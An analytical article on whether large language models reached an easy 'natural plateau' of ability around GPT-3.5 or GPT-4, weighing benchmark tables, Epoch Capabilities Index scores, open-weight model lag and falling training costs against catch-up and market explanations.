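# Do language models reach an easy plateau of ability before progress slows?

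## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The natural plateau hypothesis is that many developers easily get LLMs to a certain level of ability, but that progress beyond that level is much harder for reasons inherent in the technology. Observers began to suggest this in late 2023 about the level of GPT-3.5, the model OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a year earlier.

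By December 2023 several competitors had roughly caught up with GPT-3.5, but none had clearly caught up with its successor, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. LMSYS, an academic research group, runs *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. On 7 December GPT-3.5 Turbo was rated 1112. Four competing models were within 10 points of it: Claude 2.1 (1118) and Claude Instant (1108) from Anthropic, Tulu 2 (1105) from the Allen Institute for AI, and Yi-34B (1102) from the Chinese company 01.AI. The June version of GPT-4 was rated 1153, and the newer Turbo version was rated 1217.

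Zvi Mowshowitz looked at these ratings in *AI #42* (2023), one of his weekly surveys of AI news, and posed the hypothesis as a question. He asked whether there was a "'natural' set of LLM abilities that is relatively easy to get to", after which developers have to work a lot harder. Two more models, Google's Gemini Pro and the French company Mistral's Mixtral, then received almost the same rating. Mistral had claimed that Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* (2023). A week later, in *AI #43*, Mowshowitz wrote of a "pileup at exactly 3.5-level" and thought it looked increasingly like "some sort of natural barrier".

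The idea grew out of remarks by several people, who did not all have the same level of ability in mind. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in October 2023 that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. He placed it at GPT-4, though he admitted he could be wrong, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. When Google announced Gemini that December, its published scores for the largest version, Gemini Ultra, were only slightly better than GPT-4's. Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on Google’s Gemini and GPT-4*, asked whether language models were "close to a plateau", and thought it could be telling that a company with Google's resources had not far surpassed GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* suggested, explicitly as a guess, that returns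 to scaling up conventional models were diminishing.

The idea that models are easy to make comes from Willison, who wrote in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* that language models had turned out to be "actually quite easy to build" and named eleven organisations that had built a good one. He was surprised that nobody had beaten GPT-4. But his list covers models better than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which is a lower standard than GPT-3.5.

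In about three months, the supposed plateau rose by a whole generation of models, from GPT-3.5's level to GPT-4's. By March 2024 Willison had counted four new models, from four different companies, that were released within four weeks and scored near or above GPT-4. Alberto Romero (2024), in *The GPT-4 Generation*, asked why the best models all cluster around one level of intelligence and why that level is GPT-4's. Marcus, in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, saw a tentative "convergence at GPT-4 levels". This rise counts against the view that GPT-3.5 marked a natural barrier, since several companies had just passed it. A defender can reply that the real barrier was GPT-4's level all along. But if the plateau is always at the level of OpenAI's last major release, it may reflect competitors catching up with the leader and be little evidence about language models themselves.

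### What the terms mean

A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. *Process vs. Product* gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which the model predicts "Paris", the obvious next word. The prediction comes from a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Mowshowitz relayed an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, with wide error bars.

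Pretraining loss is the average error in a model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) on text it has not seen, so lower is better. More exactly, it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If that probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

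Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. For compute *C*, the loss is *k* · *C*^(−*a*), where *k* and *a* are positive constants. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Multiplying compute by ten always cuts the loss by the same fraction. If *a* were 0.05, for example, the cut would be 11 per cent.

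A pretrained model can continue text well but is not yet good at helping people. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Nathan Lambert (2024) judged in *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* that pretraining was still most of the work but that learning from human feedback had also long been necessary.

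Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. "GPT-3.5 level" and "GPT-4 level" mean scoring about as well as those models on a stated set of tests. A model that does so may still be worse at other tasks. Lambert, for example, expected freely downloadable models to match GPT-4's published scores during 2024 but still be far less useful in conversation.

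Two further measures are meant to be broader than any single exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 118.2, Claude 2.1 scores 118.3 and Mixtral scores 118.0, though the error range on each spans roughly ten to twelve points. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154. The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, its 50 per cent time horizon is one hour. Both measures can be used to track the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in each of them to 2024.

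### Three things called a plateau

People who said "plateau" in 2023 and 2024 could mean that rival models had reached similar levels of ability, that the best models were improving more slowly, or that scores on a test were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Mowshowitz began with the first meaning and Gates with the second. Each of the three can happen without the others.

Suppose 1,000 tasks are ordered from easy to hard, and the number a model can do is a perfect measure of its ability. Suppose the only public exam consists of the easiest 500. A leading company and its best rival each release one model a year for three years.

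| What happens | Leader's tasks | Rival's tasks | Leader's exam score | Rival's exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals bunch together | 200, 300, 400 | 190, 290, 390 | 40%, 60%, 80% | 38%, 58%, 78% |
| The frontier slows | 150, 300, 310 | 50, 100, 110 | 30%, 60%, 62% | 10%, 20%, 22% |
| The exam runs out of room | 500, 700, 900 | 300, 350, 400 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 60%, 70%, 80% |

In the case where the rivals bunch together, the two companies are never more than ten tasks apart, but both improve by a hundred tasks a year and the exam still has tasks left to solve. Someone who looked only at the gap between them might conclude that progress had stopped. In the case where the frontier slows, the leader barely improves in the third year, while its rival is still far behind and many tasks remain unsolved.

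The full exam is misleading because a saturated test can look like both of the other plateaus at once. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Here the leader adds 200 tasks a year, and its lead over its rival grows from 200 tasks to 500. But its exam score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so the leader seems to have stopped improving and the rival seems to have halved the gap.

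In practice, researchers have no such pool of tasks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, it is hard to establish either bunching or slowing from scores alone. Even when models are far from a test's maximum score, equal gains in score can reflect different gains in ability at different points on the scale.

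### Four premises and what they predict

The hypothesis needs all four of the following:

1. Many independent systems gather at one level of ability.
2. That level is cheap to reach.
3. Beyond it, each further gain costs markedly more, or comes more slowly.
4. The cause lies in the data or the training method, and not in how laboratories behave or how people build tests.

The hypothesis predicts that systems will cluster on several different kinds of test, and that each cluster will stay at the same level as new systems keep scoring there. A smooth spread of scores would count against it, and so would a cluster that rises whenever the leader does. The systems also need to be independent, because models that share an ancestor or learn from the same model's outputs have an obvious reason to end up alike. Four of the models in the December 2023 ratings (Starling, OpenChat, OpenHermes and Zephyr)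 were versions of Mistral 7B with extra training. Lambert pointed out that most of the data people used for such training derived from GPT-4 or a related model such as Claude. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

If the level is cheap to reach, teams with modest budgets and no access to the leader's secrets should reach it soon after they start trying. Microsoft reported training its small model Phi-2 on 96 chips for 14 days, which Willison estimated would cost around $35,000. But Phi-2 scores 107 on Epoch AI's index, eleven points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, so on the central estimates it did not reach GPT-3.5's level, though the error ranges overlap. Mowshowitz was undecided. In the same post where he asked about an easy level, he wrote that OpenAI must have important "secret sauce", given how difficult others had found it to match even GPT-3.5.

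Catch-up could also be mistaken for an easy plateau, because later developers usually find it easier to reach a level that a leader has already reached. If every level becomes easy to reach a year or two after someone first attains it, then GPT-3.5's level is not special in this respect. For the hypothesis to hold, that level must have been easy to reach in a way that higher levels did not later become.

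The claim about rising difficulty implies that a given increase in compute, money or time should add a good deal of ability up to the plateau and much less past it. Ordinary diminishing returns don't produce such a bend. Under a power law, each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, but this is true all along the curve, so no point divides an easy stretch from a hard one. Someone who believes in a plateau at GPT-3.5's level therefore needs to explain why the difficulty jumps there.

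The ratings that prompted the hypothesis do not clearly show such a jump. GPT-4's June version led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points, and GPT-4 Turbo led the June version by 64, so OpenAI's second step above GPT-3.5 was larger than its first. Mowshowitz remarked on this contrast. The ratings measure voters' preferences, which are a poor guide to how hard either step was. These figures also cover only one company, though the models that clustered together in the ratings came from developers following it.

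The premise about causes matters most, because without it the other three only describe what has happened in the industry and give no reason to expect the plateau to last. The best early argument for it came from James Betker (2023), in *The it in AI models is the dataset*. Betker, who worked at OpenAI, had watched many training runs and concluded that nearly all models with enough size and training time converge to the same point if they learn from the same dataset. His examples were image generators, where quite different designs ended up producing the same images. If language models behave the same way, and if every company trains on much the same internet data, their models should reach similar levels of ability. This would explain why the models converge, but not why it would be hard to improve beyond that level, unless better data is hard to get.

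The rival explanations concern companies' choices. Mowshowitz believed that Google had set out to match or exceed GPT-4 as quickly as it could, had used scaling laws to work out what that would take, and had stopped to publish once it got there. Companies that aim at the same target will tend to reach similar levels of ability, however hard further progress is. Willison suspected that OpenAI had tricks it had not shared, in which case its lead would last as long as it kept them secret. For the period after GPT-4, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points to the rapid growth in demand for AI products, which gave companies reason to build smaller models that were cheaper to run for so many users. A company that uses its improvements to lower running costs will appear to have stalled on a chart of ability.

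These accounts lead to different predictions. If data or method sets the level of the plateau, more money and competition should do little to raise it, while new kinds of data or training should raise it for everyone who adopts them. If targets, secrets or running costs set the level, models should improve when a company aims higher, when know-how spreads or when larger models become affordable to run, even if the basic method stays the same. A plateau specific to one method limits only those who keep using it. The guess in Understanding AI was of this kind. It was that progress with conventional models might be slowing, and that further progress might need significant changes in how models handle long inputs and reason about abstract concepts.

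## Did rival models gather at the same level?

The ratings that suggested a plateau in December 2023 reflect only which answers visitors to a website preferred. In the same month, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), nearly all of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published a stricter comparison, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. They tested Google's Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral on ten datasets, using the same prompts and scoring rules. They could not include Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced but not yet opened to the public.

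Besides MMLU, they used BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks), four sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDIV and MAWPS), two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and ODEX), the translation test FLORES, and WebArena, in which a model carries out instructions on websites. They ran MMLU twice, once asking for the answer directly and once asking the model to reason step by step first. Higher scores are better on every test.

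| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, direct answer | 65.2 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 80.5 |
| MMLU, step by step | 62.1 | 70.1 | 59.6 | 79.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.5 | 71.0 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 78.0 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| SVAMP | 81.1 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 92.6 |
| ASDIV | 85.3 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
| MAWPS | 96.5 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 98.7 |
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 74.4 | 45.1 | 76.8 |
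| ODEX | 39.9 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| FLORES, languages Gemini Pro supports | 53.3 | 52.4 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| FLORES, all languages | 21.7 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 48.2 |
| WebArena | 7.1 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 14.9 |

The three cheaper models scored close together on knowledge and most of the mathematics. When they answered MMLU questions directly, they scored within 3.6 points of one another, and GPT-4 Turbo scored nearly 12 points above the best of them. GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 15 points on GSM8K. Akter and colleagues concluded that Gemini Pro was close to GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly worse on every English-language task.

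GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral scored far apart on code. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74 per cent of the HumanEval problems, almost as many as GPT-4 Turbo, while Gemini Pro solved 60 per cent and Mixtral 45. On ODEX, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first. On WebArena, Mixtral completed about one task in seventy, compared with one in eleven for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first premise of the hypothesis requires models to score at a similar level on several kinds of test, and these three did so on only some.

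Even on MMLU, how closely the three models group depends on how the questions are asked. When they reasoned step by step, Mixtral dropped from first to last, and the spread in scores grew from 3.6 points to 10.5.

The models also had different weaknesses. Gemini Pro chose answer D far too often on multiple-choice questions, which the researchers took as a sign that Google had not trained it much on that format. It also did worse on longer questions, which affected the GPT models less, and it lost track of the swaps in puzzles about friends trading books. These differences count slightly against James Betker's idea that models trained on the same data end up at the same point. If training on the same internet text had determined their ability, we might expect the models to share weaknesses as well as total scores. But the differences could also come from the training that each company added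 after pretraining.

The only figures for Gemini Ultra were Google's own. Zvi Mowshowitz averaged them over the benchmarks on which GPT-3.5 also had a score. Gemini Ultra averaged 80.1, GPT-4 averaged 79.05 and GPT-3.5 averaged 61. If GPT-3.5 counts as 3.5 and GPT-4 as 4, a straight line through the two puts Ultra at 4.03. He then raised this to 4.1, partly because improvements matter more at the top of a scale. This is a crude measure, since it averages percentages from unrelated exams that Google selected. Still, Ultra was only about one point ahead of GPT-4, which was 18 points ahead of GPT-3.5. Google's two main models had almost exactly matched OpenAI's two, which a single natural level would not explain.

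### GPT-4's year alone

GPT-4 had no equal for about a year. In early February 2024, almost everyone who spent serious time with language models still thought it was the best for most tasks, Willison (2024) recalled a month later in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*. Then Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February, Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, and Inflection released Inflection-2.5 on 7 March. Willison doubted that Mistral Large quite beat GPT-4, but people he trusted rated Claude 3 Opus as the first model that clearly beat it.

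Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are broadly consistent with his view. Epoch AI scores the original March 2023 GPT-4 at 126.2, Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.2. Mistral Large scores 121.0, closer to the slightly weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.9.

By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The next longest leads were those of OpenAI's o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84). From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026 there were 17 leaders, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher central estimate as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

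These short leads usually ended when OpenAI beat its own record, so they don't show that rivals now catch up within weeks. Of the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. OpenAI's longest unbroken lead as a company in that period lasted about seven months, from April to November 2025. That is still much shorter than GPT-4's lead, so rivals have been catching up faster than they did then, though not always within weeks.

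GPT-4's long lead is evidence against the idea that its level was easy to reach. Despite its resources, Google had no better model on the market for eleven months. In March 2024 that level looked like a natural place for models to gather, but whatever made it look that way was absent in the summer of 2023.

### Plateau or catch-up?

On any single day, a natural plateau and ordinary catch-up look the same, with many models at one level and perhaps a leader above them. Scores over time can distinguish the two, because new models should keep getting the same score year after year if there is a plateau, but should score higher as the leader improves if they are catching up.

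The ECI suits this test because it covers a long period. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from the scores of models that have taken more than one. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher scores, so scores can keep rising after models reach the top of the easy tests. The units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150), but the test uses only the order of the scores to check whether later rivals pass the old level.

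The table shows the best score each group had reached by each date, based on Epoch AI's data. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download. Small models here have a published size of at most 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Yi-34B counts in both of the last two columns.

| By the end of | American leader | Best open-weight Chinese model | Best small model |
|---|---|---|---|
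| 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Yi-34B, 117.0 | Yi-34B, 117.0 |
| 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | Phi-4, 131.0 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | gpt-oss-20b, 136.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, 145.0 |

The top score among American models rose 36 points in two and a half years, compared with 35 for open-weight Chinese models and 28 for small models. The best Chinese model followed the American leader without catching up, staying between 8.6 and 10.5 points behind at each of the four dates. The best small model fell further behind the leader, from 9 points to 17, though by the end of 2024 one small model had passed the original GPT-4.

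GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 118 on Epoch AI's list. The list has no models released after September 2024 that score between 116 and 120, and none released after April 2025 that score below 134. Epoch AI does not score every model and often leaves out very small ones, so developers certainly still make models as weak as GPT-3.5. But they do not seem to get stuck at that level when they are trying to do better.

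Rival models were also less bunched around GPT-3.5's level than the ratings suggested. Epoch AI's list has scores for 50 models from 2023, and each five-point band from 90 to 120 contains six or seven of them, including the band around GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant score above 120. Many of the 50 were small versions that nobody expected to compete, so it is also fair to compare only each company's best model. By that measure, Mistral, 01.AI and Google finished 2023 within about a point of one another, at 117 to 118, with Meta and Alibaba around four points lower. So there was some bunching among companies, though each score has an error range of roughly ten points.

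A better case for a plateau comes from August 2024, when the best models from Anthropic (130.0), OpenAI (129.1), Meta (129.0), Mistral (127.5) and Google (127.2) were within three points of each other. This group included the highest-scoring model at the time. OpenAI's best model was only three points above its GPT-4 from 17 months earlier. These scores would have seemed to support the idea of a barrier at GPT-4's level.

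The gathering lasted a few more weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They scored about 136, and by April 2025 DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all passed that score. These models relied on a new kind of training, so their success does not show that the older kind was still making good progress. The older method may have reached a plateau. But this argument cannot support a plateau at GPT-3.5's level, because several companies had passed that level before reasoning models appeared.

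Some companies did fall behind. In the summer of 2025, Meta's best model scored 133 and Mistral's 135, both more than ten points below the leader, and Meta did not rejoin the group close behind the leader until April 2026. Looking only at the companies near the top at any given date makes catching up seem more automatic than it is, because it leaves out those that fell behind.

The newest scores for a large number of companies, from mid-August 2026, are bunched together again. The best models from Moonshot (157.3), Google (157.1), Alibaba (156.4), xAI (156.2), DeepSeek (155.2) and Meta (155.2) are within 2.2 points of each other, behind Anthropic (162.5) and OpenAI (161.7). This cluster is at least as striking as the one Mowshowitz noticed in December 2023, and it is nearly 40 points higher.

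### How far behind are open models?

The lag of open-weight models behind the leaders gives another way to apply the test. If open developers had reached a natural level in 2023 and stayed there while the leaders got past it, their lag would have grown by a month every month and would now be about three years.

By every recent estimate, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about seven points, so *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

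A four-month lag does not fit very well with a gap of eight points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Comparing the dates when models reached the same scores gives longer lags too. An open-weight model first matched the original GPT-4 after 16 months (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, in July 2024), o1 after seven months (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3), and GPT-5 after about eight (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6). The estimated lag evidently depends a good deal on the method, and four months looks like the low end.

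The answer also depends on the subject. In the newest figures, from autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In August, the British government's AI institute had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Semafor's headline suggests the gap is narrowing, while Epoch AI describes it as "widening slightly", but they refer to different tests over different periods.

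All of these numbers may make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, though even ten months is far less than three years. One explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. If so, part of the bunching on public benchmarks comes from test preparation.

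### Why rivals might bunch anyway

Rival models have clustered at a similar level of ability at several moments, though that level has moved over time. At least three explanations for this clustering do not need a natural plateau, and some are better supported than others.

The simplest explanation is money, because companies that buy similar quantities of similar chips and train for a similar time should end up with similar models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. Its estimates for rivals released in 2024 are 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large 2, 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (marked as speculative), 3.0 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B. So at least four rival companies released a model that year with training compute within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the first scored versions of these models lie between 127.5 and 130.8 on the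 index. There were probably more such models, because Epoch AI has no figure for Google's Gemini models or for Claude 3 Opus.

Differences in training compute also help to explain why no rival matched GPT-4 for a year. Claude 2, one of its better-known rivals in 2023, used an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total (this estimate is speculative as well). The open-weight models near GPT-3.5's level used far less compute than Claude 2, and similar amounts to one another. Yi-34B (which scored 117) used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while Mixtral (118) and Llama 2-70B (114) each used about 8 × 10²³.

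But equal budgets explain only why the first companies to reach a level scored alike. By the end of 2024, models that scored as well as GPT-4 or better had used anything from 9 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a forty-fold range. Microsoft's Phi-4, at the bottom of that range, scores 131, close to Llama 3.1-405B, with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Better methods and distillation had by then reduced the compute needed to reach that level.

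### Aiming at the leader

Rival models may also score close to the leader because companies aim for the leader's scores. The best evidence is how Google reported Gemini Ultra's results in December 2023. Its headline score on MMLU was 90.04 per cent, against 86.4 for GPT-4 and 89.8 for human experts. To get that score, Google had the model reason through each question up to 32 times and take the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. When both models answered in the usual way, with five worked examples in the prompt, Ultra scored below GPT-4. Mowshowitz was sarcastic about the coincidence that the headline score fell just above the two thresholds that mattered.

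Gemini Pro also cost about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo when Akter and colleagues ran their tests, at $1 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output. GPT-4 Turbo cost ten times as much for input and fifteen times as much for output. A company that wants to match a rival's price needs a model cheap enough to run at that price, which limits the model's size. If Google was matching OpenAI's price, Gemini Pro resembled GPT-3.5 Turbo because both companies were targeting the same part of the market.

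Smaller companies measured themselves against OpenAI as well. Inflection advertised its new model as approaching GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Willison (2024) quoted the claim in *Inflection-2.5* and remarked that he had not known GPT-4's compute was public. Lambert by then saw the large companies' evaluations as marketing, and expected those of open-model makers to become marketing too once they matched the scores in OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

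There is good evidence that developers were trying to beat GPT-4's published scores, but it is harder to show that this target slowed anyone's progress. A company that has just matched the leader has every reason to advertise it, whether it stopped there on purpose or could get no further. The idea of a target is supported by how developers matched the leading models' scores more closely on famous tests than on obscure ones. Mixtral, for example, beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the best-known exam of the time, but lost badly on WebArena. The difference between public and private benchmarks also supports this idea.

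### Holding models back

The remaining explanation is that companies release a model only when it can match a rival. The released models would then cluster near the leader even if the unreleased ones varied widely in ability.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. In the first half of 2024, each new leader beat the one before by very little. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, GPT-4 Turbo passed Claude 3 Opus by 1.1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each added 1.2. We would expect such small margins if companies released each model as soon as it was ahead, but also if they were all improving slowly. The differences are also well within the error ranges.

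Large companies do publish models that are well behind their rivals'. Amazon released Nova Pro in December 2024 with a score of 123.9, when OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 136.6. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score of 133.0, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood at 144.6. If companies also hold some weak models back, they don't do it strictly enough for that alone to produce a tight cluster of scores.

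Of these explanations, similar budgets have the most direct support for early 2024, and deliberate targets have the most direct support for Google's two models in December 2023. Neither explanation implies that the models will stay at their current level, because budgets grow and the target rises whenever the leading developer releases a better model.

### Convergence in 2026

People still report that the leading models have converged. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, found that eight of ten leading chatbots "converge on a statistically indistinguishable ceiling", all within 2.9 percentage points of each other. Taken alone, this result looks like a natural plateau.

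In a study on a different subject, 47 people compared the chatbots' answers to each of 62 questions with one expert-approved reference answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each answer matched it. The researchers converted the rating to a deviation, (5 − rating)/4, so a perfect match gives 0 per cent and the worst rating gives 100. The eight chatbots deviated by 77.6 to 80.5 per cent. Claude and Gemini deviated by 47.0 and 49.4 per cent.

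An excellent answer that differs from the reference gets a bad rating on this measure, and Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture correctness. They also note that raters who picked numbers at random would have produced a deviation of 50 per cent. Eight of the world's best-known chatbots therefore did much worse than chance, which would be implausible if the measure captured ability. The study puts ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot about two points apart, while the strongest models that OpenAI and Mistral released in April 2026 are 19 points apart on the ECI. These may not be the same models, because the study used whatever version each website offered by default. The study measures how closely chatbots reproduce one particular answer, so its result is not evidence of a plateau in what they can do.

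The ties at the top are stronger evidence because they come from broad tests of ability. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equal first on its Intelligence Index, at 53. They are almost level on the ECI too, at 166 and 164, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models are close together in the same sense as Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 were, but they are 40 points above GPT-4, and Astra scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than its two-month-old predecessor.

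The total scores also hide differences between the models in individual subjects. When Lee split the ECI by subject, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The top models still have room to improve. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer versions of these two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

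## Why a level already reached becomes cheap for others

GPT-3.5's level of ability is now cheap to reach, as the second premise of the natural plateau hypothesis requires. But this supports the hypothesis only if higher levels, such as GPT-4's, have not become cheap in the same way.

### What makes a training run cheaper

The price of a training run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that better chips increase the second number by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66. For example, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful. At 49 per cent a year, the same run costs a third less each year, and less than a third of its original price after three years.

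Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. The early scaling laws of 2020 led developers to spend most of a bigger compute budget on making the model larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they built to test it. Any developer can adopt the published rule for free, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that this change alone cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models.

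Better-chosen data has a similar effect. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were building collections such as UltraFineWeb from scrapes of the whole web and training a separate program to pick the pages that would improve a model most.

A company that follows a leader also avoids some of the leader's research costs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. That money pays for experiments as well as final training runs. Once the successful ideas are public, other developers can use them without repeating the failed experiments.

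The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how quickly shared improvements add up. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia chips, and every record-holder's code is open to the next contestant. The training time fell 31-fold over 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by METR. Perhaps a factor of four came from catching up, because the starting program lacked improvements that researchers had already published. But the contest also produced a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training), which Z.ai and Moonshot later used in their large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

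Developers can also train a smaller model on more text to reach the same level, which takes more computation in training but less in use. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, and each token the model handles afterwards takes about 2*N*. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens reaches some level with the least training computation. As a rough rule, a model with a third of the parameters needs ten times the text to reach the same loss. The smaller model therefore has 10 billion parameters, trains on 6 trillion tokens and takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with 1.1 × 10²³ for the larger one. It saves 4 × 10¹⁰ operations on every token it handles in use, so its total computation, including training, falls below the larger model's after about 6 trillion tokens. Researchers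 call such a model overtrained.

### How fast the compute falls

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the combined effect of algorithms and data. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in parameters and training data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

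Extrapolating this rate over the whole period implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, and warned that some innovations may help large models much more than small ones. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. With newer data, the interval for the yearly gain has widened to between 1.5 and 64 times.

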